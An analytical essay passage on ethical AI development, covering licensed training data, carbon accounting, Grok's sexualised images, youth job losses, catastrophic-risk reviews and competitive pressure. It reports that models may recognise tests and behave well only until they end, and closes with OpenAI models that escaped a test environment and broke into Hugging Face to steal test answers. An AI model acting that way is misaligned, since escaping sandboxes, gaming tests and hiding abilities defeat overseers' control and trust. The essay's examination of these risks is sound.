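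The team then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion. On more than half the tests, the first beat models of the same size trained on as much unlicensed text. It was strongest in academic knowledge and programming and weaker in everyday common sense, probably because freely licensed text includes few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sport. The second roughly matched the models it was compared with, including Meta's Llama 2.

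Those rivals date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than either Comma model on most tests. To compare the quality of the text alone, Kandpal and colleagues also trained small, otherwise identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on Comma's data outperformed those trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test, but the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored highest on most. Permitted text is therefore nearly as good per token as the best unlicensed text.

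One of the collections it beat was Common Corpus, a multilingual set of about 2 trillion tokens that Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Common Corpus*. The comparison slightly disadvantaged Common Corpus, because the tests were in English and it contains much less English text. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models of their own and report that these perform comparably to others of their size. Their claim holds for grammar, where the larger model scored 79.7% and Google's similar-sized Gemma 3 scored 79.9%. But on choosing which of two endings fits a story, the larger model scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing, while Gemma scored 59.4%. Langlais and colleagues accept that the collection alone is big enough only for small models.

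The two teams also disagree about which licences to trust. Common Corpus draws on a catalogue of scientific papers and a set of YouTube transcripts that Kandpal and colleagues rejected because the licence information was unreliable.

Even a genuine open licence isn't quite consent to AI training. A biologist who chose one for a paper in 2012 agreed to almost any reuse, but she didn't have chatbots in mind, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge. Many of these licences also require credit, which a model can't reliably give for a particular answer. She receives no payment under the licence either. Still, she chose to let strangers profit from her work, unlike the novelists whose books developers took from pirate libraries.

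### Refusals applied to old data

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released a model called Apertus in September 2025. They used public web pages unless the site had opted out of AI crawling. This looser rule allowed them far more text.

Many sites began blocking these crawlers only in 2023, when archives already held years of copies. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how the team applied the refusals backwards:

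1. It ranked websites by how much text they supplied, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
2. It downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. Where the file blocked AI crawlers, it deleted the blocked material from every crawl since 2013.
4. Where it found no file, it kept the text.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English ones. Enough remained to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

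The loss was small partly because robots.txt captures only some objections. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that sites fully blocked crawlers from 5% of the text in C4, an older web collection, but restricted 45% through their written terms of service. Respecting those terms would cause a much larger loss. It would also have protected the photographer Robert Kneschke, whose agency banned automated copying in plain English.

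Apertus also has a safeguard against reciting its training data. When the training program measured the model's errors, it skipped about 2% of the tokens, choosing each one based on the 50 tokens before it. It therefore skipped the same tokens each time a passage was repeated, and the model never learned them. The team planted passages from old books in the data up to 128 times, and the finished model generally reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen.

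The exceptions were famous texts such as the Bible and the US Constitution. Web copies of these texts differ slightly in layout, so different tokens are skipped in each, and the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. The model closely reproduced only 22 of 10,672 test passages, but the same could happen with a bestselling novel, which may also be online in many slightly different copies.

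### What Apertus gave up

The larger Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Llama 3.3, Meta's model of the same size, scored 87.5%. In programming and mathematics, Apertus averaged 54.4% and Llama 74.3%. Apertus did better than Llama at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language.

The consent rules probably explain only part of the gap. Before instruction training, Apertus matched an earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama on general language tests, though it already trailed on factual knowledge. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most rivals had an extra round of trial-and-error training in mathematics and programming, which doesn't require anyone's consent. OLMo 2, another model with published data and code, scored 77.9% on MMLU with less than half as many parameters as Apertus. Apertus's builders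 also trained it on 1,811 languages, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the consent rules.

One experiment comes closer. The team trained the smaller Apertus model to follow instructions, once with a standard set of examples and once without those whose licences were restrictive or unclear. The paper reports an average loss of 5.8%, although the 13 scores it lists give a loss of 6.7%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the two scores for MMLU, which was marked in two ways. Under the stricter marking, the score fell from 51.3% to 25.3%, while the average of the other 11 tests didn't change. Part of the drop may come from the filtered model failing to give answers in the required format, which would be easier to fix than a loss of knowledge.

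The energy figures are good by the industry's standards but incomplete. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the larger model took 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming that 4,096 chips each drew 560 watts for about 90 days. This is roughly a quarter of the 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the largest Llama 3.1. CSCS relies on hydropower and cools its machines with water from Lake Lugano, all of which it returns. At the average American carbon intensity, the same electricity would have produced about 1,900 tonnes of emissions. But the energy estimate covers only the chips during the main training run, leaving out cooling and earlier experiments. The statement that the centre consumes no water also covers only cooling, not evaporation from hydropower reservoirs.

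Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also interpret images and reason step by step. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it is the original model trained further, with the larger version trained on another 2 trillion tokens. One of the project's leaders says in CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

Its users have had mixed results. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate official documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. Liip, a Zurich agency, has not used the model for clients because its answers still stray too far from the sources it is given. An engineer at another Swiss firm estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. That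 would put it level with the best models of late 2023, which many people were already paying for.

Publishing everything also doesn't make the information easy to understand. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave the public summary of Apertus 1.5's training data a C for transparency, with about 2% for the part on crawled data (AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026)). In it, the developers say they used crawlers but give no details. A programmer can find much of this information for the first version in its code and technical report, but a novelist shouldn't have to search through those to learn whether Apertus used her website.

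### Licensed music

The non-profit Fairly Trained certifies generative models whose developers had permission for all their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* accepts training data that the developer owns or has licensed by contract, along with openly licensed and public-domain work. Many of the certified companies make music or sound. One of them, Boomy, says people have used its platform to create more than 18 million songs, and the virtual metal band Frostbite Orckings trained its model on material its own team created (Fairly Trained).

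These companies show that a business can sell AI products without scraping. Music is an easier case than most, though, because a few musicians can record a useful training set in a studio, whereas a general chatbot needs text on nearly everything. Fairly Trained awards its certificate based on a written submission, and the certificate covers consent but not whether musicians were paid fairly. It can also apply to a single model inside a larger product. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives the example of an image generator that combines three models, often trained on different data and sometimes supplied by other companies.

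### Counting carbon from the factory onwards

Hundreds of volunteer researchers built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They tested a rule about measurement by trying to count the emissions from the model's whole life cycle. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the final training run used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, which caused about 25 tonnes of emissions. Including equipment manufacturing and the rest of the electricity needed to run the machines raises the total to 50.5 tonnes. The final run accounted for only about 37% of the emissions from the project's computing, and the rest came from trial runs, evaluation and similar work.

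France's mostly nuclear grid kept the total low. At the average carbon intensity of the American grid, the same 433 megawatt-hours would have caused about 166 tonnes of emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, using a general method that assumed a different location and power mix. Outsiders who have to guess these two facts can be wrong by a factor of three or four, and a developer can correct them by publishing both.

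*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a newer and broader study on the same supercomputer, attributes 21.1 tonnes to a much smaller model. That total includes the model's share of manufacturing the chips, storage, power equipment and cooling system, as well as diesel and leaked refrigerant. The study also reports 76 cubic metres of water used on site. This excludes the water used to generate the electricity, which would more than quadruple the figure at the average rate for French power stations.

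Measuring emissions this way takes some staff time but doesn't make a model less capable, so a developer that keeps its figures secret has no technical reason to do so.

### What the builders documented

In this table, "documented" means the builders published enough for an outsider to check the main facts, "partly" means something important is missing, and "unknown" means the main report or certificate has no useful information. Hardware covers the chips and the emissions from making them. Release covers what the builders made public and whether they tested the model for harmful output.

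| Model | Energy | Water | Hardware | Data labour | Consent | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Documented | Unknown | Documented | Partly | Partly | Documented |
| Comma | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Documented | Partly |
| Common Corpus models | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Documented | Partly |
| Apertus 1.0 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Documented | Documented |
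| Models certified by Fairly Trained | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |

A "documented" cell can describe a practice that some people would object to. Apertus's builders, for example, documented that they kept text from sites with no robots.txt file, which a critic may think they should have deleted. An "unknown" cell isn't evidence of harm. Training the larger Common Corpus model took 23,040 chip-hours, or about 16 megawatt-hours if each chip drew 700 watts, which is less than a thousandth of the figure for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

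The teams that were strictest about text published the least about energy, while BLOOM's team was less strict about text and published more about energy. None of the teams documented data labour well. Apertus's builders say that volunteers among the staff and students at the two universities labelled 800 prompts, but most of their instruction examples came from collections that other people had made. Nearly 300,000 of the examples were conversations with ChatGPT, which depend on the work of the people who wrote and rated answers for OpenAI.

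### Would the same rules work for the largest models?

All these models are small by current standards. Training the larger Apertus took about 80 times as much computing as the larger Comma run, and the largest Llama 3.1, from 2024, took five times as many chip-hours as the larger Apertus. Some rules are no harder to follow for a huge model, since a developer can read a robots.txt file or an electricity meter just as easily.

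The supply of text is a more serious limit. Even if they shared no text, the filtered Common Pile and Common Corpus would together provide only about 3 trillion tokens, a twelfth of what Qwen3 used. Comma's second run already had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and repetition brings diminishing returns. A leading developer that used only openly licensed text would run short almost immediately. Under the Apertus rule it would have plenty, at least until many more sites object. Developers willing to pay for licences could fill some of the gap.

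The shortage of permitted text may ease. Langlais and colleagues argue that ordinary web crawlers miss a great deal of open material, such as scanned books and reports. Developers also increasingly improve models through trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which takes less text. Nobody has trained a model this way on permitted text at the scale of the leading models, so whether it could match them remains a guess.

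These projects provide almost no evidence on whether AI hardware can be sourced ethically, because Apertus and the Common Corpus models ran on ordinary Nvidia chips that depend on the same mines and chip plants as everyone else's. A university can choose a hydropowered computing centre, but it can't easily find chips with traceable minerals and chemicals.

The most awkward problem for Apertus is that its training used text written by models built with less care. To teach it which answers people prefer, the team had five versions of Llama and Qwen write sample answers. It then used a scoring program built on Llama to grade most of them, and Qwen to grade those on controversial subjects. Meta trained Llama on pirated books, so an author who blocked every AI crawler could still contribute to Apertus through Llama, even if the Swiss team respected her wishes. Her influence would be very faint,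 since these answers mostly teach style and judgement, but Apertus still benefits from copying that its own rules forbid.

The stricter projects aren't completely free of this. Langlais and colleagues repaired badly scanned pages with a tool built on Llama 3, and the tool sometimes rewrites damaged passages instead of correcting them. Kandpal and colleagues transcribed their videos with Whisper, a speech program that OpenAI trained on audio from the web. Using Whisper seems a much smaller compromise, because a transcript mostly repeats what the speaker said.

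Comma avoids training on machine-written text, but it only continues passages and is not a finished assistant. Turning it into an assistant without using other models' answers would require people to write and rate many examples. A team that did so would depend less on unlicensed books and more on data workers, whom it would have to pay and treat decently.

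## Harm from released systems to people who did not choose them

Even if a developer licenses every book it trains on and pays its data workers well, a schoolboy could still use its model to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The boy is the main wrongdoer, but his guilt doesn't clear the developer, because blaming one person more doesn't require blaming another less.

### When a developer shares the blame

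A developer's responsibility for misuse depends mostly on whether it could foresee the misuse, how easily it could have prevented it, how much control it kept after release and whether it profits.

A developer isn't obliged to prevent every harm it can foresee. Every developer knows that scammers will use its chatbot to write letters that seem to come from a bank. But a scammer's request looks much like an honest one, and a filter strict enough to stop most scammers would also block bank clerks and people who teach others to spot scams. The developer should watch for accounts that produce such letters by the thousand, but it can't reasonably stop every scammer. A request to undress the woman in a photograph is easier to deal with because its purpose is clear and it has hardly any honest use.

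A developer that runs its model as a service can close accounts and change the model overnight. If it releases the model as a file instead, it loses that control, and users can strip out the safeguards. More of the testing therefore has to happen before release. Losing control doesn't excuse the developer, which knew it couldn't take the file back. Profit has more bearing on what a developer should do after harm occurs than on whether it did wrong. A company that earns fees from a harmful use has a reason to be slow about stopping it, and arguably shouldn't keep the money.

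### The Grok images

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on Elon Musk's social network X, where users can ask it to alter a picture and it posts the result for everyone to see. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between that day and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. In many cases, users had asked it to remove the clothes of women and children.

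The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated about 3 million over 11 days, including images of men and children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH extrapolated this total from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, 65% of which its AI-assisted analysis classed as sexualised.

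CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed minors. That estimate must come from only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine who had consented. The 3 million is therefore a count of sexualised images, not of victims. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

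X limited the feature to paying users on around 9 January and added technical blocks on 14 January. Engadget cited reports that the separate Grok app still undressed real people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform.

Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok (Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*). Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against such images.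 In mid-October Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation.

X said in January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. They should, but xAI also does badly on all four considerations. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and after 31 December users were making the requests in public. The company restricted the feature within about two weeks, so it could probably have launched without it. Grok ran on xAI's computers and published the pictures from its own account, so xAI did more than supply a tool. For several days, only paying customers could use the feature. Charging may deter casual abusers and make the rest easier to trace, but it also meant that X was selling access to a feature it knew people were abusing.

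### Work lost to AI

People who lose work to AI are harder to count, and it is harder to say whether anyone has wronged them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed in 2022).

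Experienced workers show no such gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap among young workers comes mainly from less hiring rather than more departures. It appears mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and not in those where they use it to help them do the work themselves.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also found that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports the loss as 75,000 hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people left their jobs too, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

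Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a firm with 100 staff normally loses ten people a year and hires ten graduates to replace them. If only six leave one year and it hires six, its headcount stays the same, but graduates have four fewer openings. A study of hiring would find a 40% fall, while a study of headcount would find no change.

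Researchers also disagree about the cause. The American gap is so wide partly because young people in less exposed jobs did well. In Canada, hiring fell for that group too, which suggests a cause other than AI, such as a weak economy. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the American gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and persists when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to rates.

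They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They present their finding as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect. AI has probably kept some young Americans from getting a first job, but nobody yet knows how many.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, that wouldn't mean anyone did wrong. A 23-year-old has no right to a job that an employer no longer needs a person to do. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that disappointed competitors have no claim to protection from this kind of loss unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Customers also can't have the gain without the loss, because the money they save on a cheap translation is money a translator used to earn.

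Mill's view is convincing about any single sale, but the usual reason for letting competition ruin people is that society as a whole benefits. Under the fair-benefit test, it matters who gets those benefits. The defence works if people who lose out can find other work or share in the gains, but it is much weaker if the gains go mainly to the owners of AI companies while many young people never start a career. Most of the duty falls on governments because they can tax the gains and pay for retraining, while no developer could find the particular graduates whom other firms didn't hire.

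Employers may also be creating a future problem for themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on know-how from practice and mentoring. Somebody has to teach beginners that know-how, but each firm saves money by leaving the teaching to other firms.

### The risk of a severe accident

A severe enough AI accident could hurt anyone, including the many people who will never appear in a Grok picture or whose trades AI hardly affects. One danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A misaligned model with enough ability and access could do damage on a very large scale.

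Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates this risk as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous report rated it "very low". Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, or severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It also expects its safeguards to limit most of the damage if it is wrong. But it admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that recognises a test could behave well only until the test ends.

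METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

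So the review could not establish that the models were aligned. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it did neither, and the conclusions stayed the same.

If models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, such a verdict weakens with each more capable model and may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. It again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

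Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public still has to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, since helping rivals go faster could itself add to the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

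### Whether anyone may impose that risk

Imposing the risk may be wrong even if it really is low. A driver who takes a blind bend at twice the speed limit and happens to meet nobody has done no damage, but the people who live round the bend have grounds to complain.

The simplest way to judge a risk is to multiply the harm by its probability. A hypothetical activity with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten million people would count as causing 1,000 deaths a year, and it would be permissible if its benefits outweighed them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this method ignores who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he argues that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk. That right alone would forbid driving, so he allows an exception for risks that belong to a fair social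 system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving meets this condition because drivers endanger one another to a similar degree and nearly everyone gains from having roads.

AI development fits this exception badly. A fisherman in Bangladesh who has never used a computer may be in as much danger from an AI catastrophe as an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco. She chose her job and is well paid for it, while he imposes no comparable risk on her and has no say in what her employer releases. He might gain from better storm forecasts, but that benefit alone doesn't make the arrangement fair to him.

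Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them afterwards. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will otherwise kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The second vaccine gives every child better prospects, but about 1,000 children would die, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick thinks we should judge by the prospects beforehand and choose the second vaccine.

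He seems right about the vaccine. Judging a risk only by how its worst-off victim fares afterwards would also forbid air travel, because planes occasionally kill people on the ground. But judging beforehand is stricter on developers than it looks, because each person's own prospects have to be acceptable. The engineer's large gain can't make up for a risk to the fisherman if the fisherman gets nothing. Judging beforehand also requires someone to estimate the risk, and METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a high one.

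Frick's vaccine case also differs from AI in that nearly all of the children will survive whatever happens, while an AI catastrophe might kill nobody or a very large number of people at once. One person's chance of dying could be the same in both cases. If losing an entire country is worse than losing the same number of people scattered around the world, considering each person's prospects separately misses the difference.

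### Benefits to people who never use AI

Developers can reply that delaying a release also harms people, because those who never use an AI system can still gain a lot from it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians a tool built on an OpenAI model that checks their decisions during a visit and warns of likely mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

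The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients reported feeling afterwards, and OpenAI staff took part in the research. Still, patients benefited from fewer wrong diagnoses, in a country that bears some of the burdens of making AI.

This is a good reason to put such tools in more clinics. It would justify a risk to the fisherman only if the benefit depended on taking that risk, and it doesn't. The tool ran on a much less capable model than the ones METR reviewed, so a pause in building stronger models wouldn't take it away from anyone. As with energy savings, a developer should credit a new model only with benefits that wouldn't exist without it.

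Some benefits would pass this test. A stronger model might help find a malaria drug that no earlier model could, and the people it would save have a claim too. If the same people face the risk and get the drug, their position is close to that of Frick's children, and the case for going ahead is fairly good. If they are different people, the developer should at least make sure those at risk can also get the drug, and their governments should have a say before release. When people lose work, society can take the benefits first and pay compensation later, but nobody can compensate people who die in a catastrophe, so the developer has to make its case before it releases the model.

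## Whether competition rules out ethical development

A developer that delays a release to show that it is safe has rivals that may not wait. They may also pay data workers less, buy dirtier power and copy books without asking. If customers then choose the cheaper or newer model, the careful developer loses money and the harm happens anyway. This suggests an argument that nobody can build leading AI models ethically while companies compete to build them:

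1. A leading model requires enormous amounts of computing, data and labour.
2. Developers can afford this only because other people bear part of the cost, such as underpaid data workers, unpaid authors and neighbours who breathe the exhaust.
3. A developer that paid those costs itself would lose to one that didn't.
4. So no developer can build ethically and stay in the lead.

If the argument is sound, replacing careless managers with conscientious ones would change nothing.

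Critics of the industry mostly argue for the claims about scale and cost. The journalist Karen Hao (2026), in *Data Rich*, compares AI companies to old empires, which grew rich on other people's land, labour and resources. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) had already described AI as an extractive industry that depends on mined minerals, cheap labour and data taken at scale. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make similar charges on the radio programme This Is Hell!, discussing AI as "a massive carbon sink" built on stolen work and exploitative labour. In a 2025 WIRED column, the journalist Reece Rogers made the narrower claim that ethical generative AI doesn't exist yet. That could be true simply because no large developer has seriously tried.

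### Is scale necessary?

Hao doesn't think all AI has to be built this way. She told Democracy Now! that she objects to Silicon Valley's "scale-at-all-costs approach". In an interview with Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*, she traces that approach to OpenAI. DeepMind, now part of Google, was already pursuing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work), but in her account it didn't treat this as a race or assume that it needed enormous resources. OpenAI set out to lead by using bigger models, more data and more data centres, and the rest of the industry followed. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute adds that cloud-computing companies have dominated AI labs for a decade and can afford scale more easily than smaller rivals.

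This history explains why companies chose scale, but it doesn't show whether they needed it. Hao told The Intercept (2026) that the infrastructure is "not technically necessary". That is true of speech transcription programs, but harder to believe of the strongest general-purpose models, since the models built under stricter rules were useful but well behind them. The impossibility argument therefore applies only to the leading general models, not to specialized software such as a hospital's program for reading X-rays.

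### What decent pay and a carbon price would cost

Sama's lowest Kenyan salary was about $238 a month. Tech Policy Press interviewed a worker, Grace, who was earning about $230 before tax after more than a decade at the company. Doubling the minimum for all 1,108 people who lost their jobs in Nairobi would have cost at most 1,108 × $238 × 12, or about $3.2 million a year. According to the IEA, five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres and equipment. That is about $46 million an hour, so the pay rise would have equalled about four minutes of their spending.

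The result for whole countries is similar to the result for Sama. Banerjee and Hamza cite industry estimates that about 70,000 people worked in data annotation in India in 2021, and put the Indian market at around $250 million. Even the world market for collecting and labelling data, estimated at $3.77 billion for 2024, is under 1% of the five companies' capital spending.

Carbon costs more, at about $35 billion a year. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. The cost assumes a price of $200 a tonne, close to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide.

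| Change | Extra cost per year | Share of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Double Sama's minimum wage for 1,108 people | $3.2 million | 0.0008% |
| Double all spending on data annotation in India | $250 million | 0.06% |
| Double the 2024 world market for data work | $3.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Pay $100 a tonne for data-centre emissions | $17.5 billion | 4.4% |
| Pay $200 a tonne for data-centre emissions | $35 billion | 8.8% |

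The carbon rows cover every data centre in the world, not only those used for AI, so they overstate what five companies would owe for AI. But they leave out emissions from making hardware and buildings. If those are 30% of the total, as one review found for digital technology generally, the cost at the $200 carbon price would be $50 billion.

Measuring these costs against capital spending also makes them look too small, because that money isn't spare. The IEA says data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund themselves, so they need outside investors, who may not want to pay for voluntary improvements. Revenue is a fairer comparison. A data centre that draws one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. At the average implied by the IEA's figures, 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it causes about 3,160 tonnes of emissions, which would cost $316,000 at the lower carbon price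 and $632,000 at the higher one. Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre earns at least $10 million a year per megawatt, so the carbon bill would take 3 to 6% of revenue. That would hurt a company that already loses money, but companies could still afford to develop leading models.

So companies could afford to build large models without underpaying data workers. Hao recalls that when she reported on Kenyans who filtered violent and sexual text for OpenAI at about $2 an hour, the company said this was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. The filtering may well have been necessary, but the workers could have been paid more for it.

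### Delay, licences and harms that money can't repair

Delaying a project can cost a company far more than raising wages. The Southaven gas plant could power computing that might bring in $7 billion a year, so waiting six months for cleaner turbines would mean forgoing $3.5 billion in revenue, over a thousand times the cost of doubling the Sama workers' pay. The company might recover some of that revenue later, but its chips would be six months older by then.

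The cost of books is highly uncertain. Anthropic downloaded at least seven million pirated copies, which would cost nearly $22 billion at the rate in its settlement, about $3,100 each, or $35 million at $5 each. Many copies are probably duplicates, which would lower both totals. An owner can also refuse to sell a licence at any price, as Thomson Reuters refused ROSS, or sell one developer an exclusive licence. Even a wealthy developer that respects a refusal may have a worse model than one that ignores it.

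The argument that competition makes ethical development impossible is much stronger when ethical development requires time rather than money. Developers could afford decent pay and probably a carbon price. But they have to prevent trauma and deaths instead of paying for them afterwards, which often means working more slowly or giving something up.

### Why affordable restraint can still fail

Suppose two equal developers, A and B, each earn $10 billion a year in profit when both cut corners. Taking care costs a developer $1 billion. If only one takes care, its model comes out later or costs more, and $3 billion of profit moves to its rival.

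The table shows A's yearly profit in billions of dollars; B's profits are the same with the roles reversed. In the column where outsiders bear the harm, they might be data workers or neighbours. In the column where developers share it, the risk is an accident that would damage the whole industry, and each developer that cuts corners adds an expected loss of $2 billion a year to both companies.

| A's choice | B's choice | Outsiders bear the harm | Developers share the harm |
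|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | Takes care | 9 | 9 |
| Takes care | Cuts corners | 6 | 4 |
| Cuts corners | Takes care | 13 | 11 |
| Cuts corners | Cuts corners | 10 | 6 |

When outsiders bear the harm, A earns more by cutting corners whatever B does. A makes $13 billion instead of $9 billion if B takes care, and $10 billion instead of $6 billion if B cuts corners too. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners, although each would still make $9 billion if both took care.

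When developers share the harm, they end up with 6 each instead of the 9 each they would have had if both had taken care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI safety in these terms. Both developers therefore have a selfish reason to want a rule that binds them both. But when outsiders bear the harm, the developers make 10 each by cutting corners and 9 each under the rule. They could easily afford the rule but have no financial reason to ask for it.

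A rule that applies to every developer works if breaking it is unprofitable. When outsiders bear the harm, a developer gains $4 billion by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so a $5 billion fine would be enough if every violator were caught. If the government catches only half of them, the fine must be more than $8 billion. Where the rule works, a careful developer no longer loses customers to a careless one, and each pays only the $1 billion that care costs.

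The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the $3 billion that moves to the rival. For data workers' pay, the real figure is probably close to zero, because a cost this small would hardly change the price of a subscription, and a developer might even recover it through a better reputation. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for low wages. It is a better excuse for refusing a six-month delay, since many customers can switch to a newer model in an afternoon.

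### Developers ask for common limits

Developers now make this argument about haste themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

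The signatories of the statement described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, want the option of a slowdown, along with a neutral body that can verify one and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. They had recent reason to worry, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

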